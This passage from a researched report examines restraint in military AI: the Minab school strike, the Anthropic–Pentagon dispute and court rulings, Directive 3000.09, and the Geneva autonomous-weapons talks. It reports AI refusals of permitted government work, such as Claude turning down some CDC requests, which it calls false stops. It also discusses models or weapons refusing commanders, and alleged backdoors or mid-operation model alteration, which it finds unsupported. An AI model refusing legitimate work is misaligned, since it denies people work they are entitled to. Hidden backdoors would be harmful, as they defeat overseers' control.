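One check apparently did work. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, Cohen writes that databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one on the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it directly contributed to the mistake. The New Arab describes the warnings as alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old information.

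If CNN's sources are right, Minab is the clearest known case of people overriding automatic restraint with disastrous results. The software flagged the age of the information but didn't identify the building as a school. That warning was enough to justify another look, but the people with authority to order one went ahead without it.

A warning that information is old is also easy to dismiss, because most old information about buildings is still true. To use invented numbers again, suppose 300 of 1,000 targets carry the warning and three of those have become civilian sites. A commander who ignores every warning will be right about 99 percent of them and will still attack three civilian sites.

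A locked stop would work better here than in most situations, because it could last only until somebody had checked the target. If rechecking each of the 300 sites took half an hour, 15 analysts could finish in ten hours. Some targets, such as a missile launcher about to move, can't wait that long, but a building that has stood in the same place for more than a decade usually can, especially when the attacker chooses the day the war begins. The opposing argument is that a surprise attack works best if it hits everything at once, so leaving out 300 targets for a day could give the enemy time to react. That might justify postponing the whole attack or accepting a smaller one, but it is a weak reason to bomb a site without rechecking it.

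Human Rights Watch makes the legal version of this argument, holding that a force cannot use time pressure it created to excuse skipping precautions. Its *Iran* (2026) concluded that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

#### A warning that staff expected and did not get

According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described almost the opposite problem, in which some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The system combines more than 150 sources of data and reportedly worked with Anthropic's Claude. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake.

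Both accounts could be true. Senior commanders may have dismissed warnings in one program while staff below them took the lack of a warning in another as reassurance. The second mistake is an error of omission, which the experiments with cadets couldn't measure. Holland Michel feared that machine refusal would lead to the same mistake, but here people seem to have relied on a safeguard that the supplier denies having promised.

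Speed made both mistakes more likely. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners had begun their target lists earlier, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent approving a target. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Maven helped reduce some of the work on those lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map civilian surroundings and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, and no one from those teams reviewed the school.

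How much AI was to blame is disputed. Former military officials cited by Military Times said that people, not AI, were at fault, because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven. This matters for assigning responsibility, but less for deciding whether to rely on automatic restraint. If the software's warnings depend on data that people don't update, and commanders are free to ignore those warnings, these are weaknesses in the restraint, just as a faulty camera would be.

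In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second attack the same day, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd. The report is not a court judgment and is not legally binding. The White House did not address the details. A spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Trump has conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubts that anyone can ever establish this conclusively.

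After the attack, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. This is the closest thing to a success for software checks in the public record of the Iran war, and it comes from one unnamed source. An anomaly isn't necessarily a civilian site, and it isn't clear whether anyone cancelled a strike because of one.

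### Why successful stops are hard to find

Investigators could reconstruct the Zaporizhzhia attack because it happened in a city, killed people and was one of a series in which other drones failed to explode. If the software had instead detected a queue of cars at the pumps and turned the drone away, it would probably have crashed in a field. Drivers usually don't know when a drone has turned away from them, and anyone who found the pieces would have taken the crash for an ordinary malfunction.

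Armed forces also have reasons to keep quiet about a stop that worked. Publishing what makes a weapon abort would tell an enemy how to trigger an abort. False stops are embarrassing and reveal a weakness. Petrov's decision remained secret until the 1990s, even though it was a very successful case of restraint.

As a result, the public record doesn't show whether an army's software restraint works well or doesn't exist. If one army ordered 100 unlawful strikes and its software stopped 99 of them, while another army had no such software and carried out one unlawful strike, journalists would find one bombed building in each case.

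Some failures also leave no record. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, which makes a violation harder to prove and easier to deny. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that nobody can verify afterwards what such a drone saw. The missing cases are more likely to involve soldiers in a trench than children in a school, so the record is probably least complete for attacks on people who were wounded or trying to surrender.

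The same bias affects the evidence on overrides. The warnings before the Iran war became news because commanders ignored one and missiles hit a school. Commanders seem to have ignored others too, and nobody outside the military knows how many of those targets were correctly labeled in the database. An unbiased estimate would need a log of every warning, stop and override, including those that turned out well. A limited search found no armed force that has published such a log.

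## When a supplier's limits met a military customer: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armed forces publish little about when their software stops an attack, but a dispute over limits on the military use of AI went to court in 2026 and left a detailed public record. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, barred the US military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and the administration declared the company a risk to national security.

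### How a contract term became a security risk

The best source is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, models for national security work. The terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development among the permitted uses. The terms always excluded "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon didn't treat these exclusions as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of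 vetting and signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Yet the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who could set limits, not about a particular weapon.

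A US raid in Venezuela made the argument worse. On 3 January, US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in an operation that involved more than 150 aircraft, according to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. He took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Press reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court identify the operation as the Maduro raid and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that summarises the court's opinion.

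Lin found little to support that fear. The record doesn't show whether the executive was asking about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. There is also an ordinary reason to ask such a question, since Anthropic can't see the military's requests to Claude and can find out whether a customer is respecting its terms only by asking.

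Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might tamper with military systems. Lin later pointed out that threatening to invoke the Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

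Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters that declared it a supply chain risk, each under a different law. That morning, Michael sent Amodei what appears to be new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

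The war with Iran began the day after the ban. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job* says Claude reportedly helped analyse intelligence and plan operations, but there is little public evidence for this. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said that people made the final decisions. A limited search found no first-hand account of what Claude did.

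If the military did use Claude, the phase-out in Trump's order allowed it, and Anthropic's terms permitted intelligence analysis for strikes that people approved. Anthropic's two limits would therefore not have prevented the attack on the school in Minab, even if Claude had helped prepare the list of targets.

### Contract terms, trained refusals and a feared off switch

The dispute mixed up three kinds of restraint that work in different ways.

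| | Contract terms | Trained refusals | Remote shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop a forbidden use | The military keeps its promise | The model declines the request | The company disables or alters the model during an operation |
| What Anthropic can do after delivery | Complain, sue or end the contract | Nothing until it trains a new version | Nothing, on the evidence Lin accepted |
| Known example | The bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Probably the refusals at a US public health agency | None |

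The two bans were contract terms, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A unit that connected Claude Gov to an autonomous weapon would have broken the contract, but these terms alone would not have kept the weapon from operating.

The record's main example of Claude refusing government requests is from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That version has separate filters that can intervene in real time, so training may not explain every refusal. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked the solution.

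These were false stops, like many of the refusals in tests of language models on military questions. The supplier could also undo them easily. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* reports that Anthropic was already retraining Claude Gov to accept work that Claude usually refuses, such as handling classified information. A limited search found no documented case of Claude Gov refusing a request during a military operation.

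In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the model might contain backdoors. Anthropic replied that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a delivered model, and Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to the contrary. A delivered model doesn't change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't interrupt the model. By August the government had backed away from the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

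Michael's memo also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role" in military operations. He later said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Lin described the same proposal as an offer to permit exceptions. Both descriptions can be true, because the proposal would have made the ban more flexible but also given a private company the power to lift it while an operation was under way. This is the closest thing in the record to the "veto" that Hegseth complained about, although it would have applied only to the two excluded uses.

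### Judge Lin's ruling

One of the two letters relied on a 2010 law that Congress passed for fear of attacks on the Pentagon's computer systems through a globalised technology industry. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August 2026 Lin set aside the designation under this law. She held that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that his decision was arbitrary. She also held that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond before the penalties took effect. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

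Much of her reasoning concerned the government's conduct. After the government dropped its claim about backdoors, its only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was "trust", and it based its distrust largely on the company's public criticism. Michael had kept negotiating after calling Anthropic hostile. Officials were also discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work, which would make little sense if they expected the company to sabotage it. Nothing in the file showed that the Pentagon had considered a milder measure.

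Both sides agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Lin objected only to the much broader penalties, and she did not rule that the Pentagon had to accept the two limits.

### What it means to "manipulate" a model

The second letter relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly limited financial loss to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

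The 2018 law refers to "any person" where the older one refers to an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate the product. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", a definition Anthropic quotes in a later court filing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude in a way that denies the customer some of its functions. RedState reports that Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than merely a risk. He did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition doesn't depend on motive.

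Anthropic's inability to alter a delivered model did not change the result. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

That answer is reasonable but incomplete. An armed force can't keep the same model for ten years, and any replacement might bring new refusals. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and it could keep the old one until the new one passes. Testing would reveal common refusals, but a small test could miss rare ones, just as it can miss rare recognition errors. The Pentagon would therefore need large tests for every supplier's models, including those of companies that accept all lawful uses.

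At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason for the Pentagon to be wary of Claude, and it is also why Anthropic doesn't want Claude to control weapons.

The majority had limited evidence of a danger to military operations. The law firm Steptoe writes in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the judges relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a potential Pentagon operation would violate its terms. The agency was presumably the CDC, which was not using the national security version of Claude. If the operation was the one the executive asked about, Lin's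 account differs, because she found that the record did not show what the concern was.

Reuters reports that Katsas also warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. A refusal need not make an operation fail, because staff may be able to rephrase the request, use another model or do the work themselves. The danger is real if the military has built an operation around one model and nobody has time for these alternatives.

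Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible in how they interpret the statutes. But Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the majority found that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Lin also thought the lack of advance notice made the penalties unlawful. The majority thought it was harmless because Anthropic later presented its objections and failed to persuade Hegseth.

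Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. But Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other, and courts usually assume such differences are deliberate, which supports the majority.

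Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her concern could apply to other automatic restraints. A company that built a missile to abort when it detected a red cross, as Galliott and Scholz propose, would also be designing its product not to work in some situations. The court was not considering such a missile. No defence secretary would object to a safety feature he had ordered, but on the majority's reading, a supplier's restraints are legally secure only as long as the customer wants them.

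On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

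### Elected officials and engineers

The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) that no company should dictate the terms of war, because that is a job for the federal government, including Congress. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Thayer also makes a practical objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), writing that a supplier of essential software creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses. Commanders do need to know in advance what the software will do. This objection is strong against a company that decides during a war which missions to support, but much weaker against two written exclusions that the Pentagon had accepted and could plan around.

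Anthropic wanted the weapons ban because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Lin quotes an email in which Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing its expertise in running operations. A tyre maker could similarly refuse to supply truck tyres for a fighter jet without claiming any authority over the air force. A ban based on reliability could end if the models became reliable enough.

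The surveillance ban is harder to defend in this way. Amodei argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a concern about reliability. But he also argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. That is a view about what the law should be, and Thayer's objection is stronger here, because a company that thinks a law is out of date would normally have to persuade Congress to change it. Still, Anthropic was refusing to take part in surveillance, and could not prevent the Pentagon from doing it with other software. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

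The two positions are more compatible than the public quarrel suggested. An elected government's authority to decide what force is lawful doesn't entitle it to every company's help, and a company can decline to sell something without deciding how its country fights. The conflict becomes serious if the supplier can withdraw the product during an operation, or if the military can't do without it. The six-month phase-out suggests that dependence was a more realistic problem than sudden withdrawal, a fear the record doesn't support.

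### When another company will sell

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. In a memo that the news site The Information claimed to have obtained, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater". He was writing about a rival just after losing a customer, so his remark is poor evidence of how well the layer works. Anyone assessing the layer would want to know who can change it and whether OpenAI can detect changes.

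A supplier's refusal is a weak restraint because it can't prevent a use that another supplier will support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five companies has an 80 percent chance of holding to a ban, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is then only 33 percent. Seeing what happened to Anthropic probably also makes each company less likely to hold out. A refusal can still delay the military, raise its costs, and perhaps leave it with a worse model. Anthropic's refusal also brought the Pentagon's demands to public attention.

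The Pentagon could depend less on any one company by approving at least two models for each important task, storing its data in a form that both could use, and practising switching between them. This would address much of Katsas's concern about failed operations without requiring any supplier to abandon its limits. But it would also make correct refusals easier to evade, since an officer could send a rejected request to a different model within seconds. To prevent that, the Pentagon could have the software record each refusal and require a second person to review it before anyone tried another model.

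Only an institution with authority over every supplier can set a limit that still applies when the military switches suppliers. Congress could, for example, let an independent body veto a company's transfer of a model to the armed forces and the model's deployment for any new purpose, such as selecting targets. At the time of transfer, the body could judge only the model's general abilities and weaknesses. Before deployment, it could examine the particular weapon, the test results and the conditions of use. It couldn't stop an individual strike. The body would need access to classified tests, and its members would need protection from dismissal by the officials whose plans they blocked.

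Congress could also write Anthropic's two bans into law. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude the banned uses, whichever company signed it. US policy currently regulates autonomous weapons but does not forbid them, so a contract with that wording leaves most of the decision about such weapons to the department that would use them.

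## What official rules require of human control and of the power to stop

Unless Congress acts, the main American limit on autonomous weapons is a policy the Pentagon wrote for itself. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect in January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. It governs how the department designs, buys, tests and uses such weapons. According to Breaking Defense, an official said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

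A rule that a weapon must be able to stop could mean that a person can halt it, or that it halts itself when it can't stay within the limits its commander set. It could also mean that the weapon refuses an order because the attack would be unlawful, as Grimal and Pollard want. Official texts contain a good deal about the first two meanings but almost nothing about refusal.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

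The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its policy section doesn't specify those levels or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might therefore have exercised enough judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target for a drone that nobody can call back.

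The rule on stopping is more specific. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. If jamming has cut the radio link, the weapon can't get that input and must end the attack, so a weapon built to work under jamming needs some onboard means of stopping automatically. A timer and a geofence would provide much of that function.

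The commander sets those limits, so the rule can prevent only attacks the commander didn't intend. A drone sent to attack military trucks is not working as intended if it attacks an ambulance, but one sent to attack a hospital is working as intended when it hits the hospital. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, have the same gap. They call for systems that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and that can be deactivated if they show unintended behaviour. MinAI's check for an unexpected red cross would serve that principle well, but the principle doesn't call for software that blocks an attack the commander wants.

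Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. The policy section doesn't specify that they must be able to do this after launch. It makes approval easier in some roles for weapons with a human supervisor, which implies that the Pentagon may also approve weapons without one.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. Semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person selects, are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend a base, a crewed ship or a deployed drone against objects such as missiles. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Somebody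 would have to decide whether an update that removed a restraint was that large a change.

The directive applies only to weapons. On a plain reading, it doesn't cover software that just ranks targets or language models that just give advice.

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Testing and two rounds of review make it harder to field a carelessly designed weapon, but they are less of a check on a weapon that the Pentagon's leaders want, because all the reviewers belong to the Pentagon.

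### An update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) had listed January 2023 as the latest revision, and in July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. A limited search found no sign that the Pentagon had issued it by late November, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

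The memorandum suggests what a new version might contain. It directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that the AI must also be "steerable, and controllable", and that contracts must ensure no company or adversary can prevent its use, disable it or materially modify it.

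Those contract terms would rule out the remote off switch that the Pentagon feared in its dispute with Anthropic. They would also rule out a model that a company has trained to refuse some tasks, but only if a refusal counts as preventing use. A weapon that refused its commander's orders would be hard to reconcile with respect for the chain of command, unless someone higher in the chain had ordered the check. For example, if the defence secretary had a ban on attacking hospitals installed, that ban would still be an order from a superior.

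The Pentagon has also rewritten its doctrine for choosing targets. It approved the new text in April without publishing it, and Bloomberg reporters later reviewed a copy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries their report, describes a planned shift from systems where people initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It recognises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines.

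The passage is in a chapter about the future, so it isn't evidence of what US forces do now. But the shift would greatly affect restraint. If a person has to initiate each attack, no attack starts while that person is busy, unsure or cut off by jamming. If software initiates attacks and a person only monitors them, an attack goes ahead in those cases unless the weapon has an automatic stop. The person can stop an attack under both arrangements, at least while the link works.

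A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That is stricter than the directive, which lets supervised defensive weapons select and attack incoming missiles by themselves. The department could also drop this position more easily than the directive, because a statement to reporters isn't binding.

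### How closely Pentagon projects follow the guidelines

On 14 October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The 10 projects included tools that identify targets automatically. The GAO compared the projects with six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which encourages practices such as real-time monitoring.

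Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its 10 approved posts by February.

The sample is small, only ten officials describing their own projects, some of which were at an early stage, and the memo is not binding. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because without monitoring the Pentagon wouldn't learn how often a weapon had failed to stop when it should have, or whether an update had made it worse.

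### Britain, Ukraine, China and Russia

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that people always choose targets. One official told the *Financial Times* that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That argument is strong when human approval takes time that the defender doesn't have, as when missiles are approaching a ship. It is much weaker for an attack on a building, because the building won't move while someone checks it.

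A limited search found no Russian, Chinese or Ukrainian policy comparable to Directive 3000.09. Public information about their policies comes mainly from press accounts of diplomatic talks. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine supported a new international agreement on autonomous weapons or was willing to accept one. Ukraine reportedly bans AI in the final stage of an interception, but its former defence minister has described a drone that chose its own targets in Crimea.

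RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* lists China and Iran among the states that supported an agreement or were ready to. Their support is weak evidence about their weapons, because any government that expected Russia to block a treaty could support it without expecting to be bound by it. Diplomats told *The Guardian*, RBC-Ukraine's source, that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks.

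### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new protocol.

In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The German foreign ministry said the experts had adopted a two-level approach that would ban weapons wholly outside human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

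The American and Russian delegations had spent about 15 hours amending the draft. According to RBC-Ukraine, they removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, which reposts an article from the German site heise, adds that the elements lack provisions on traceability, predictability and reliability. The elements also leave out AI that helps people choose targets, such as the software Israel has used in Gaza. These accounts don't mention time limits, deactivation or a person's power to intervene during an attack, and a limited search didn't find the text itself.

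The members met from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to agree a treaty within a year, while the United States proposed five years. Early on 21 November, the conference gave the experts two years. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the experts will "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. They will also recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. But the experts must work by consensus, so the states that prevented a mandate for a binding treaty this year could also block one in 2028.

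Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiations on a binding ban, while LB.ua puts supporters of a new treaty at more than 100. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The heise headline describes all 163 as wanting a ban, but a government could vote for an "instrument" and still prefer one that isn't legally binding. Some states are also hard to classify. Germany told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but might support a different mandate, while RBC-Ukraine counts it among the states that opposed binding rules.

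### Reasons for and against a treaty

The United States and Russia both oppose binding rules, but the press accounts include few of their reasons. American officials said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but still rejected a binding treaty. Some delegates argued that existing international humanitarian law is enough.

The ICRC agrees that existing law applies, and bases many of its proposed limits on it. For example, the duty of precaution may require a commander to use a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if using it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. This is the closest existing law comes to requiring a weapon that people can stop. But the duty covers only feasible choices, and a commander whose other drones keep losing their radio links could argue that no such weapon was available.

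The ICRC wants a treaty to make such limits explicit before armed forces get used to ignoring them. It cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before those weapons had spread. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because using one is like firing blind. It would also prohibit those that target people, because a person's legal status can change faster than a stored profile can account for. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and within limits on time, area and the number of strikes. The Russian drone sent to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have broken the limits on targets and places, whether or not anyone could have stopped it.

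Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants similar prohibitions. Human Rights Watch, a founding member, argues in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that a weapon that identifies people by heat, weight or sound reduces them to data points. It also expects courts to have trouble holding an operator criminally liable for a machine whose actions nobody could predict. The treaty proposed in the report would require meaningful human control, which could include an operator's ability to intervene.

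Before the conference, the campaigners argued in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that some states had used the consensus rule to block progress. The 2025 report recommends a forum that decides by vote. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a precedent. Governments negotiated it outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Those three countries' weapons are among those that matter most, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not legally bind them if they stayed out, though it could still restrain its members and might put some pressure on everyone else.

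### Who must be able to stop the weapon

| Text | A person's power to stop the weapon | The weapon's duty to stop itself | A duty to refuse an unlawful order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (in force) | Operators need procedures to deactivate functions, not necessarily after launch | Yes, if it can't keep to its commander's limits and gets no further input | None |
| ICRC proposal | Supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | Self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary | None |
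| Human Rights Watch proposal | The operator's ability to intervene, as part of human control | Limits on time and area, but no specific duty to self-deactivate | None |
| Geneva mandate of 21 November | Left to the experts | Left to the experts | Left to the experts |

Neither side in the treaty debate has much reason to ask for weapons that can refuse orders. Campaigners want people to make decisions about force, and software that overruled a commander would take such a decision away from a person. Armed forces want weapons that do what commanders intend. An army could still voluntarily add a check for red crosses to its missiles, as Galliott and Scholz propose. It could later remove the check, and under the American directive it would need a new senior review only if the change took the missile outside its original approval.
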